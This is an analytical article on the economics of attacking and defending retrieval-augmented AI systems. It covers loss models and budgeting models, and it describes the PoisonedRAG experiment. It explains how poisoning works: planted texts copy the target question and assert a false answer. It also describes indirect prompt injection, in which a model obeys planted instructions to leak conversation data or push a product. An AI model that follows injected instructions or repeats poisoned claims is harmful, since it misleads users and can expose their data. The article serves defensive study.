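# Costs and Benefits of Attacking and Defending Retrieval-Augmented AI Systems

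## How AI systems answer from retrieved sources, and where attackers can enter

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering software around a large language model. On its own, a language model answers from patterns in its training data, which ends at some date and leaves out private files. A RAG system finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. Google's AI Overviews and the search service Perplexity work this way, as do many assistants that companies run over their own manuals, contracts and policies. The answers are more current, and readers can often trace them to a source. But anyone who can change the documents can change the answers without modifying the model.

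How serious this is for an organisation depends largely on how much it costs an attacker to change the documents, how often the change reaches an answer, how much a wrong answer harms the people who rely on it, and how much prevention costs.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator gathers documents into a knowledge base, the collection the system searches, and software cuts them into passages and indexes them. In the common design, the software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the retriever (the component that picks relevant documents) converts the question into an embedding too and returns the few passages whose embeddings are most similar to it. Systems that search the open web usually send a query to a commercial search engine and take its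 top results.

*Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the next step. For a question q, the retriever fetches documents D = {d₁, …, dₖ}, and the system combines q and D into one prompt, p = [q; D], which the model answers. Suppose an employee asks a company assistant which bank account a supplier uses. The retriever returns five passages, perhaps from two invoices, a contract and some emails, and the model replies with the account number that appears in them. The model receives the question and passages as a single text, and nothing in the basic design establishes which passages are trustworthy.

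A planted text is more likely to reach the model when the operator passes it more passages, that is, when k is larger. *KEPo* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that store their knowledge as a graph of linked facts, measured where planted texts ranked in the search results of one such system. In the system's global search mode, a planted text came first in 5.2% of cases, among the first five in 39.3% and among the first ten in 78.2%. However, a larger k also gives the model more honest passages to set against the planted text.

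### Who can write to the sources

For an attacker, RAG systems differ most in who can write to their sources. A closed company store holds documents that the operator selected. A deep-research agent runs many web searches for one question and writes a report with citations. Ordinary AI search falls between the two. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such systems by the documents they search and the number of searches they run. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) adds the contrast between static stores and live web pages.

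| | Closed company store | AI search on the open web | Deep-research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Staff, and outsiders whose documents the operator takes in | Anyone with a website; on forums and wikis, any user | As for AI search, plus whoever can write to connected private files |
| How often sources change | When the operator updates the store | Constantly, with a lag before search engines notice | Constantly, and the agent's queries also vary from run to run |
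| Searches per question | Usually one | Several | Tens to hundreds |

The main difficulty in attacking a closed store is getting a document into it. The attacker has to be an insider, steal an account, or send in a document that the operator will index, such as an invoice or a support ticket. On the open web, anyone can publish a page, but getting it retrieved is hard because it competes with every other page on the subject. This competition has created a trade in generative engine optimisation (GEO), the writing of web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or recommend it. An attacker can avoid the competition by adding a comment or an edit to a page that already ranks well and that the public can write to. Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles are the usual examples of such user-generated content.

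Research covers these routes unevenly. Of the 34 studies of AI search and deep-research security that Luo and colleagues coded, 23 assume an attacker who publishes new pages and only three assume one who edits existing pages. None covers an attacker who controls the search service or the crawler.

Deep-research agents are harder to attack because they write their own search queries, which the attacker can't know exactly even if they know the topic. Many rounds of searching can dilute the influence of a single planted page among dozens of others. But they can also help the attacker, because what the agent retrieves early shapes what it searches for next.

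### Poisoning, prompt injection and corrupted training data

Poisoning means adding or editing documents so that a system that retrieves them gives the answer the attacker wants. In the supplier example, the attacker adds a page with a different account number to the shared folder. For the attack to work, the retriever must select the page, and the model must give the attacker's answer when the page is in its context. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

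Indirect prompt injection also uses a planted document, but this one contains instructions, which the model follows as if its user had given them. The model might send part of the conversation to an outside address, or recommend one product regardless of the evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It attributes the problem to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares the attack to SQL injection, a decades-old technique of typing database commands into a web form.

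A filter that looks for commands can detect a page with injected instructions, but a page that merely states a wrong account number contains no command. Luo and colleagues argue that defences built on separating instructions from data don't work against such pages.

Both attacks differ from corrupting a model's training data, which is what NIST means by "data poisoning." Someone who corrupts training data inserts or alters examples before or during training. The damage is stored in the model's parameters, so it reaches every product that uses the model. A planted document does not change the model. It affects only the questions that retrieve it, and only while it stays in the source, so deleting it normally ends the problem for future answers. Removing the influence of training records is much harder. The exact method, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, is to retrain the model from scratch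 or from an earlier saved version.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers also sort attackers by how much they know about the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the system's design and parameters, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and has only an ordinary user's access. Gray-box attackers fall between the two. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, falls under the white-box case.

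The RAG literature uses "black-box" and "white-box" inconsistently. The black-box attacker in *CODE* (2026), a study of attacks that make models reason for longer than they need to, can query the system and see its answers, and may be able to edit a few public documents. The black-box attacker of Zou and colleagues cannot query the system at all. Their white-box attacker sees the parameters of the retriever but not those of the language model, which is realistic enough where a company uses a retriever that anyone can download. Two "black-box" success rates may therefore describe attackers with quite different abilities, and Luo and colleagues say that such rates are not comparable unless each study reports what its attacker knows and can do.

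### From a planted text to a loss

A planted text costs nobody anything until several further events have happened. The retriever has to select it for a question that somebody really asks. The model has to repeat the claim. Then a person or a program has to act on the answer, and the act has to do harm. Expected annual loss, the probability of a harmful event in a year multiplied by the loss it causes, becomes a product along this chain:

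Expected annual loss = W × E × A × H × N × L

- W is the probability that an attacker gets text into a source during the year.
- E is the exposure rate, the share of questions for which the manipulated text reaches the model.
- A is the adoption rate, the share of exposed questions on which the model repeats or endorses the claim.
- H is the share of those answers on which a person or program acts.
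- N is the number of questions a year on the targeted subject.
- L is the average loss per act, counting acts that turn out harmless as zero.

Each rate covers only the cases that got through the previous step, so the rates can be multiplied. For the middle of the chain, Zhang and colleagues multiply the chance of exposure by the chance of a mention given exposure to get the chance that a report mentions the attacker's product. Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the factors are correlated. If staff double-check large payments and approve small ones without checking, H is low where L is high, and multiplying the overall averages will overstate the loss. It is safer to multiply the factors separately for each type of question and add the results.

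Most experiments report the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer under a stated scoring rule. This rate corresponds to E × A when the researchers have already written to the store and picked the questions. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which allows its attacker one document per question, counts an answer as a success if it has the same meaning as the attacker's answer, whatever the wording. Its separate retrieval measure counts any planted document as a hit, including one written for another question, so it may overstate how often the intended text was retrieved.

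With invented values for everything outside the laboratory, a 90% success rate can come to very little:

0.02 (W) × 0.90 (E × A) × 0.05 (H) × 500 (N) × $200 (L) = $90 a year

Put a $50,000 supplier payment in place of the $200 and the result is $22,500, with the success rate unchanged.

Some attacks do damage even if no reader believes a false answer or acts on it. The planted documents in *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* make the model generate excessively long outputs, and those in *CODE* lengthen its reasoning while leaving the answer correct. In both cases, the operator pays for the extra computing. An injected instruction can also leak confidential data without any action by a reader. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) also lists query manipulation, in which the attack enters through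 the question and the attacker may not need write access to the documents.

### What each side pays

The attacker first needs access, which may mean a free forum account or, for a closed store, a bribe or a stolen password. Writing the texts costs little. Those in *KEPo* took about 700 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), roughly a page of prose, and an older method tested alongside took about the same. That figure excludes access and upkeep. Upkeep may well be the larger expense on the open web, where moderators delete posts, search engines take time to index new ones, pages slip down the rankings, and the attacker has to post again. The attacker also risks punishment, from a banned account to prosecution for fraud. An attacker who wants money has the further expense of turning a false answer into a payment.

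Many of the tools a defender buys or builds run on every question, even when there is no attack. One layer of the defence in *RAGuard* (2026) adds six model calls per question when the system retrieves five documents, which delays the answer and, by the paper's estimate, requires six times the computation in the worst case. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), a study of assistants that write program code from retrieved examples, found that the attack barely changed the resources used per request, which averaged 1,238 tokens and 5.2 seconds, whereas the defences increased them by adding security advice to the prompt and lengthening the responses. An operator who watches only the computing bill would probably miss such an attack.

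Defences also block some good documents, which is a less visible drawback. A defence's miss rate is the share of poisoned documents it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents it wrongly blocks. Tightening a filter usually lowers the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate, so users get less complete or more outdated answers. A company that blocks all forum pages, for example, also loses the honest advice on them. Finally, defenders have to pay staff to look into alerts, restore documents and deal with complaints.

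### Why a cheap attack does not settle the budget

Even if planting a page costs almost nothing and the worst outcome is ruinous, it doesn't follow that an organisation should take every precaution it can. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online crime, argues that if safety requires blocking every possible attack, then blocking all but one is worth no more than blocking none, and there is no basis for preferring one precaution to another. That requirement is also hard to square with the fact that most internet users ignore most security advice and escape regular harm. The article explains that attackers who want money must gain more than they spend on average, counting failed attacks and the cost of finding victims and getting paid. In an example from *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account,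 but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

This argument applies only partly to poisoning. One edited page can reach everyone who asks about its subject, so the attacker does not have to find victims one at a time. Also, an attacker who wants to sway an election or take revenge does not need to make a profit.

The size of the possible loss is no better a guide, because a defence is worth only the loss it prevents. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends on the organisation and the use. If the company's assistant in the invented example handles a million questions a year on all subjects, a filter that adds one cent to each costs $10,000 a year. That would be a waste of money if the expected loss were $90, while at $22,500 the filter would have to prevent at least 44% of the loss to pay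 for itself, even without counting staff time and the good documents it blocks.

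## Economic models of attack and defence spending

Comparing a filter's price with the loss it prevents shows whether the filter is worth buying, but not how much to spend on protection in total, because each additional dollar usually prevents less loss than the one before. Economists have modelled the choice of total budget since 2002. In the earliest models, attacks arrive at a fixed rate whatever the defender does. Later models include the attacker's costs and motive, which can make the best budget several times larger or reduce it to zero. Most of this work concerns cybersecurity in general, so applying any of these models to retrieval systems requires guessing some of the inputs.

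### The Gordon–Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model in 2002. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate it with three fixed numbers:

- p is the probability that an attack occurs.
- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that the attack succeeds against the protection already in place.
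- ℓ is the loss if it succeeds.

With no further spending, the expected loss is vpℓ. If the defender spends an additional amount z, the probability of success falls from v to S(z, v), which is called the breach function. The net benefit of the spending is the expected loss it prevents minus its cost:

Net benefit = (v − S(z, v))pℓ − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that S falls as z rises, but by less with each further dollar. The defender should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If S_z is the rate at which S changes with spending, the best spend z* satisfies the first-order condition

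−S_z(z*, v)pℓ = 1

If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the best spend is zero.

The chain from planted text to loss fits this scheme. W, the probability that an attacker gets text into a source during the year, is p × v. The loss from one successful planting, ℓ, is the product of the remaining factors, E × A × H × N × L. Restricting who may add documents lowers v, while filtering out planted passages when a question arrives lowers the exposure rate E and therefore ℓ. The same algebra covers both controls if S/v stands for the share of the expected loss that remains.

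Gordon and Loeb studied two classes of breach function:

Class I: S = v/(αz + 1)^β

Class II: S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. In class I, optimal spending never falls as a system becomes more vulnerable. In class II, it can be zero for a system whose vulnerability is close to 1, because spending hardly improves such a system. *SECAdvisor* (Franco, Omlin and colleagues, 2023), which describes a budgeting tool built on the model, therefore advises companies to concentrate on systems of medium vulnerability.

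Take an organisation with an expected annual loss of $30,000 and a class I function with β = 1 and α = 0.001 per dollar, so that S = v/(0.001z + 1). The first $1,000 halves the probability of a successful attack, and $2,000 cuts it to a third. The first-order condition becomes

30,000 × 0.001/(0.001z + 1)² = 1

so 0.001z + 1 is the square root of 30, about 5.48. The best spend is about $4,480 and the remaining expected loss about $5,480, for a total of about $9,960 in place of $30,000. A further $1,000 would prevent only about $845 of loss.

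The result depends on α, which organisations seldom know. With the same $30,000 at stake:

| α per dollar | Risk removed by the first $1,000 | Best spend | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91% | $1,630 | $1,730 |
| 0.001 | 50% | $4,480 | $5,480 |
| 0.0001 | 9% | $7,320 | $17,320 |
| 0.00003 | 3% | $0 | $30,000 |

The best spend is highest when protection is moderately effective, because very effective protection needs little money and very ineffective protection is not worth buying. For this function it peaks at a quarter of the expected loss, or $7,500. A hundredfold error in α, from the first row to the third, changes the best spend by a factor of 4.5 but the remaining loss by a factor of ten. An organisation that guesses α can therefore set a tolerable budget and still badly misjudge its remaining loss.

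An organisation running a retrieval system can estimate ℓ from its records of who asks what and how they use the answers. Laboratory attack success rates give some idea of E × A. Almost every organisation has to guess both the probability p that anyone will attempt an attack and the breach function. Franco and colleagues describe estimating α and β for real companies as a challenge even in ordinary cybersecurity, where records of attacks go back decades.

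### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb also showed that, for both classes, the best spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. This is a ceiling rather than a recommended figure. In the worked case the ceiling is $11,040, while the best spend is only 15% of the expected loss.

The ceiling also holds beyond the two classes. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, credit Baryshnikov and Lelarge with independent proofs that it holds whenever S is log-convex in z. Log-convexity means that each additional dollar cuts the breach probability by no larger a percentage than the one before.

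The argument is short. Let x be the share of the original risk that remains at the best spend, so x = S(z*, v)/v. By the first-order condition, the last dollar lowers S by 1/(pℓ), which is a proportional cut of 1/(x·vpℓ). Every earlier dollar made a proportional cut at least as large. The total proportional cut, measured as ln(1/x), is therefore at least z*/(x·vpℓ), and rearranging gives

z* ≤ vpℓ × x ln(1/x)

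Whatever the value of x, the quantity x ln(1/x) is never larger than 1/e.

Without log-convexity, the best investment can exceed 37% of the expected loss. Franco and colleagues report a published counterexample in which it reaches 50%. A simpler exception is a control that an organisation must buy whole. Suppose a company can pay staff $20,000 a year to check every outside document before it enters the knowledge base. This would remove the entire $30,000 expected loss, but hiring half the staff would achieve nothing. The company should then spend the $20,000, which is 67% of the expected loss. Several defences for retrieval systems are closer to this all-or-nothing choice than to a smooth curve. For example, a company either accepts documents from suppliers or doesn't, and an assistant either searches public forums or leaves them out. For such decisions, the 37% rule is no reason to reject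 a purchase that prevents more loss than it costs.

### Attacks that arrive in clusters

The original model covers a single period with a fixed probability of attack. Callegaro and colleagues replace the fixed probability with a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Attackers often strike in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a vulnerability or when malicious software spreads between connected systems. If attacks start from their background rate, the expected number per unit of time at time t is

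rate(t) = a + b × Σ e^(−k(t − tᵢ))

where a is the background rate, b is the jump after each attack, k is the speed at which the jump fades, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of past attacks.

In the simulated example that Callegaro and colleagues plot, a = 27, b = 9 and k = 15. Each attack directly triggers 9/15 = 0.6 further attacks on average, and those trigger others, so the long-run average is 27 × 15/(15 − 9) = 67.5. A defender who counted only attacks with an independent cause would prepare for 27, when the average is 2.5 times as high.

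Clustering also affects when to spend. In this version of the model, spending builds up protection that wears out as technology ages, and an attack's chance of success depends on the level of protection when it arrives. The defender can raise spending just after an attack, when more are likely to follow. Callegaro and colleagues report that policies of this kind do significantly better than a fixed budget, and better than policies that assume attacks arrive independently. This supports keeping some money and staff time in reserve. An operator that learns of one planted document could then pay for a search of the whole store that week, which would be wasteful to do every week.

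Losses in the model don't grow during a burst, although its designers acknowledge that real losses may. The evidence for clustering comes from ordinary data breaches and attacks on internet services, so all three parameters are guesses when applied to poisoning. Poisoning attacks plausibly cluster too, since anyone can copy a trick that works on a popular AI search engine, but estimating the parameters would require a dated record of incidents.

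### When the attacker chooses

Attackers who want money respond to what defenders do. Suppose an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and that success brings the attacker a gain of G. The attempt is worth making only if

s × G > c

This is the attacker's entry condition. The defender can therefore aim to reduce s just enough to make attacking unprofitable, instead of pushing it towards zero.

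Ebel and Mitra derive the condition for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If y attempts succeed or fail independently, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^y, and the attacker's expected profit is

G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy

The first small amount of effort is profitable only if s > 1 − e^(−c/G). When an attempt costs little relative to the gain, this is almost the same as s × G > c. For example, if an attempt costs $10,000 and success brings $100,000, the exact threshold for s is 9.5% and the approximate one is 10%.

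This model is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and knows how the attacker will respond. At intermediate success rates, an attacker who succeeds less often may try more often. With the costs just given, the attacker makes the most attempts, about 3.7, when each has a 24% chance of success. Above that rate the attacker needs fewer attempts, and below it the attacker starts to give up.

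One of Ebel and Mitra's examples has a class II breach function with α = 0.0001 per dollar and a potential loss of $100,000 to the defender. For a system with an initial vulnerability of 0.79, their formulas give the following results:

| Defender spends | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 1.8 | 94% | $93,600 |
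| $26,400 | 42% | 3.1 | 82% | $108,300 |
| $89,800 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | $89,800 |

The $26,400 in the second row is the optimal spending under the Gordon–Loeb model if an attack is certain. Against an attacker who responds to the defence, spending this amount is worse than spending nothing, because it nearly halves the success rate of each attempt but the attacker offsets most of that reduction by trying more often. The defender does best to spend enough to deter the attacker, even though this amount is 90% of the most it could lose.

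A rational attacker can therefore justify defence spending close to the whole potential loss, ℓ. The most a defender should pay is the expected loss from doing nothing, which is ℓ multiplied by the chance of a breach. When the system is weak and attempts are cheap, a determined attacker is almost certain to get in eventually, so that limit approaches ℓ. The 37% ceiling no longer applies because the last part of the spending persuades the attacker to stop. Deterrence is not always the best choice. Ebel and Mitra find three kinds of best decision, labelled "all in", "some" and "none". In this example, the best decision switches from "all in" to "none" at a vulnerability of about 0.80, so the defender of a slightly weaker system should spend nothing.

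Deterrence is expensive when attacks are cheap. If an attempt costs $1 and success brings $1,000, the defender has to keep the success rate below about 0.1% to make attacks unprofitable. On the breach curve in the earlier worked case, reducing a vulnerability of 90% to that level would cost about $900,000. Few organisations have that much at stake in a single assistant's answers.

For retrieval systems, the best-known input is the cost of writing and planting a text, followed by laboratory success rates. The attacker's gain is mostly a guess, especially when the motive is political. Two of the assumptions are also doubtful. Attempts are not independent, because a filter that rejects one planted document will probably reject similar ones. And on the open web, the attacker's gain comes from the customers of many organisations, so an organisation that protects itself removes only its own share.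 The price of deterrence therefore makes most sense for a closed store, or for the company that runs a search engine.

### Fast repair against cheap attacks

Where prevention is too expensive, the defender can still shorten the time for which an attack works. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat these as separate purchases. The defender first pays for a discovery rate m, the speed at which its testers find and close a weakness, and a repair rate u, the speed at which its staff end a successful attack. The attacker observes both and chooses an amount of search effort a. If each unit of effort finds weaknesses at rate r, the attacker gets there first with probability

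ra/(ra + m)

A successful attack then lasts 1/u on average and earns the attacker B per unit of time, and each unit of effort costs c. The attacker's expected profit is

(B/u) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The entry condition reappears in a new form. The first unit of effort is unprofitable, and the attacker stays away, once

m × u ≥ Br/c

Deterrence depends on the speed of discovery multiplied by the speed of repair, so doubling either one has the same effect. If the cost of attack halves, the product needed to deter an attacker doubles.

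Deterrence may be possible but not worth the money, and it is seldom worth it when attacks are nearly free. If the discovery and repair rates are both 1, r = 1, B = 4, c = 1, and the defender loses 8 per unit of time, the product of the two rates must rise from 1 to 4 to deter attack. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender should pay for this only if a one-unit increase in the discovery rate costs at most 1, or a one-unit increase in the repair rate costs at most 0.25. If the cost of attack falls to an eighth of its original value, these limits fall to 0.125 and about 0.004 under their formulas.

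Repair can be worth buying even when attacks become much cheaper. Majumdar and Chavan compared a defender who can buy both discovery and repair, at unit prices of 0.6 and 1.2, with one who can buy only discovery. When the cost of attack fell to one eighth of its original level, the first defender did best by buying no extra discovery and raising the repair rate from 1 to 2.4. The expected duration of compromise was then 0.30 units of time, against 0.79 for the defender who could buy only discovery, and total cost, including the remaining loss, was 4.10 against 6.57. The attacker still got in about 73% of the time, compared with 79% for the other defender, so most of the improvement came from ending attacks sooner.

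Responding after an attack works better against poisoning than against data theft, because deleting a planted document normally stops further harm, while stolen records cannot be recovered. The exception is a rare, large decision, such as a single $50,000 payment, which the planted text may affect within an hour.

The same paper examines whether testing can ever leave a system with no open attacks. If there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing finds each open one with probability at least ε, the expected number of rounds until the defender has fixed them all is at most N/ε. The proof assumes that every repair works and that no later update undoes it. If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender can eventually fix each particular attack and still always have others open. The set keeps growing for a system that searches the open web, because new pages appear all the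 time.

Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative and not calibrated to data on real attacks. An operator can measure u from its own incident records, as the time from a report to the removal of the document. The operator can't delete other people's pages from the open web, but it can stop retrieving them. The values of B and r are guesses, and the discovery rate is harder to measure than u because nobody knows how many weaknesses the testers have missed.

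### Competing websites and AI search

In generative engine optimisation, the attacker may be an ordinary business that wants an AI search engine to recommend its product ahead of a rival's, and the rival can attack in return. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by attacking, although both would be better off if neither did.

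Two websites share a market worth 1 in each period. Both decide at the same time whether to manipulate the search engine. A manipulation costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a website that succeeds alone takes the whole market. If both succeed, they share a market that has shrunk to a fraction q of its value, because users trust the muddled answers less. The average payoffs are as follows, with an example for s = 0.25, c = 0.001 and q = 0.4:

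| Situation | Payoff to the website | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| It attacks alone | 1/2 + s/2 − c | 0.624 |
| Only its rival attacks | (1 − s)/2 | 0.375 |
| Both attack | 1/2 − (1 − q)s²/2 − c | 0.480 |

In a single round, attacking an honest rival pays whenever s/2 > c. This is the entry condition again, with half the market as the gain. What might restrain a website is the future. Hu supposes that once either side attacks, both attack for ever after. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, states how much a website values next period's profit relative to today's. An attack brings a gain of s/2 − c today and costs (1 − q)s²/2 + c in every later period. Restraint is the better choice if

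δ ≥ (s − 2c)/(s + (1 − q)s²)

A higher attack cost lowers this threshold, but a defence that makes attacks less likely to succeed can raise it. With c = 0.001 and q = 0.4, a website needs a discount factor of at least 0.64 to refrain from attacking when manipulation succeeds 95% of the time. If a defence cuts the success rate to 25%, the threshold rises to 0.86, and at 5% it is 0.93. Two websites with a discount factor of 0.8 would therefore refrain from attacking the search engine at a 95% success rate but attack it at 25% or 5%. They would refrain again only if the success rate fell to about 1%.

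The gain from attacking is proportional to s, while the damage from mutual attack, which acts as a deterrent, is proportional to s². A partial defence that lowers s therefore reduces the deterrent by a larger proportion than the gain. If attacks cost nothing, they remain attractive however small s becomes.

Websites may also be able to choose how aggressively to manipulate. With a fixed cost per attack and the same example values, the most profitable success rate for a website with a discount factor of 0.8 is about 21%. A defence that caps success at 25% would change nothing, because the website would already choose a lower rate. Hu calls this a "futile defense region". The search engine would have to cap success well below 21% or raise the cost of each attack.

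It also matters whether the website pays the cost once or in every period. If c is 0.05 and manipulation succeeds 25% of the time, a website that must pay in every period refrains from attacking at any discount factor above 0.52. If it pays once and can then attack indefinitely, the threshold is 0.80. For forums and wikis, this favours repeatedly deleting planted text over a one-time hurdle such as a fee for opening an account.

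The paradox may not apply well to real search engines. It depends on businesses holding back for fear of retaliation, and a business can retaliate only if it notices the attack. In the model, each website sees exactly what the other did. Real websites see only rankings and traffic, which Hu points out would make restraint harder to sustain. Milder retaliation also weakens the paradox. If the rival attacks back only once, the required discount factor in the example with s = 0.25 and c = 0.001 rises to 0.99. A fraudster with no lawful business on the search engine has no future market share to protect and considers only whether the attack is profitable. A lower success rate still reduces the harm from fraudsters, and the harm in markets where everybody already manipulates, even if it persuades nobody to stop.

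Hu takes the success rate and the cost from published experiments. Success rates were at most 25% for manipulation through outside pages and 95% to 100% for direct manipulation in some search settings. The computing bills in one set of experiments were about $15, $50 and $450. Dividing these by a profit of $1,000 to $100,000 per period on the targeted searches gives values of c from 0.00015 to 0.45. This range covers both markets in which attacks are almost free and markets in which they are never profitable. The discount factor and the loss of user trust are guesses.

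### Capability and the scope of deployment

A company can also limit its losses by using AI for less. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to deploy an AI system and how much to spend on protecting it. The model covers business AI in general. If x is the scope of deployment and d is security spending, the firm's profit is

(θ + μ)x − x²/2 − [x/(x + d)] × λxθ − d

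The first two terms are the productive value of the system, which rises with its capability, θ, and the firm's readiness to use it, μ, minus the growing difficulty of wide deployment. The third term is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage. The damage grows with λ, which measures how badly a breach spreads through the firm, and with θ, because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more freedom to act before they have controls to contain them. Choi does not claim that capability is harmful in itself.

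If λθ is greater than 1, the best security spend is

d* = x(√(λθ) − 1)

At that level of spending, the probability of a breach is 1/√(λθ), and the best scope of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). When λθ is 1 or less, protection specific to the AI system isn't worth buying.

Taking λ = 4 and μ = 4 as an example, the formulas give:

| Capability θ | Best scope with no security risk | Best scope x | Security spend d* | Breach probability |
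|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 17% |

When capability rises from 1 to 4, the firm does best to halve its use of the system and spend 50% more on security. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It occurs when λ is above 1 and capability is below λ. Once capability exceeds λ, productivity grows faster than the security burden, and the best scope of deployment rises again.

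The result depends on access growing with capability. If the firm kept access at its original level while capability rose from 1 to 4, the same algebra would give a best scope of 5 instead of 1. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. This shows excessive access but, as Choi acknowledges, doesn't show that access grows with capability.

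The operator of a retrieval system knows which sources it searches, which private files it can read and whether it can send messages or make payments. These facts affect λ and the link between capability and access, but nobody has a scale for converting them into values for the economic model. The form of the breach probability is also assumed for convenience. The formula for d* is therefore of little use for setting a budget in dollars, though the direction of the effect is more useful. A company that upgrades the model behind its supplier assistant and also lets the assistant approve invoices increases the amount it can lose to a planted account number. If a person still approves the invoices, the company gets the better answers without that increase.

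## Laboratory experiments on the cost and success of poisoning

Laboratory experiments can help estimate the chance that a poisoning attempt succeeds and the cost of making it, both of which the entry condition in the economic models requires. In the usual experiment, researchers take a public collection of documents, insert texts that support a wrong answer to a question, ask the system that question and count how often it gives that answer. Success rates range from below 20% to above 95%. Much of the difference seems to depend on how well the attacker knows the question and how much legitimate text the model reads alongside the planted text.

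### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Many later studies build on PoisonedRAG, the 2024 experiment by Zou and colleagues. It used three standard question sets, each with its own store of documents: Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million Wikipedia passages) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million passages from web pages). The researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. For each question, they inserted five texts supporting the wrong answer.

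The texts meet the retrieval condition by opening with a copy of the target question, which makes them closely resemble it. They meet the generation condition with a passage of about 30 words that states the wrong answer as fact. GPT-4 wrote these passages, and the attacker's software tested each one by giving it to a language model as the only source and asking the question. If the model did not give the wrong answer, GPT-4 wrote another passage. The average number of attempts per text was 1.24 for HotpotQA, 1.62 for Natural Questions and 2.69 for MS-MARCO.

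For each question, the system retrieved five passages and gave them to PaLM 2, then one of Google's strongest models. The model returned the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. With seven other models, including GPT-4 and several small open ones, the rates were between 88% and 98%. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. A response counted as a success if it contained the attacker's answer as a string, which slightly overstates some of the rates.

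The system's ordinary mistakes explain little of the attack's success. Without an attack, the system answered only 70% to 83% of the questions correctly, but when the planted texts contained the question without a false passage, the attacker's answer appeared in just 2% to 6% of cases.

The number of planted texts matters more, because five is also the number of passages the system retrieves. On Natural Questions, 96% of the planted texts were retrieved, so the model usually had almost nothing else to read. The 97% is therefore mainly a measure of whether a model repeats a claim on which nearly all its sources agree. Zou and colleagues also varied the mix of planted and ordinary passages directly, with these success rates:

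| Planted texts among the five passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text among four ordinary ones still won about half the time.

### What the attacker got for free

Zou and colleagues put the texts into the store themselves, and nobody looked for or deleted them. The experiment therefore assumes access (W = 1 in the loss chain) and measures only exposure and adoption, E × A. It cannot show how often anyone attempts such an attack, what the account or the bribe would cost, or whether a reader would lose anything by believing the answer. Many of the target questions are trivia, such as who wrote the theme music for *Mission: Impossible*.

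The attacker also knows the exact wording of each question. This is plausible when thousands of people type the same few words into a search engine, but less so when users of a company assistant describe their own problems in whole sentences.

Of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, 0.3% retrieved a planted text, and none of the answers changed. Users who ask about anything else would notice nothing. But the attacker needs new texts for every additional question, so the work grows in proportion to the number of questions targeted.

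### One text or five

Planting five texts for each question may be unrealistic. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that outnumbering the correct passages is expensive and makes the attack easier to detect. They had a language model judge which of the top five retrieved passages were relevant for 50 questions from Natural Questions, without any attack. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four.

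This helps to explain why two planted texts out of five succeeded 76% of the time in PoisonedRAG. The other three passages are often irrelevant, so the planted texts may equal or outnumber those that give the right answer.

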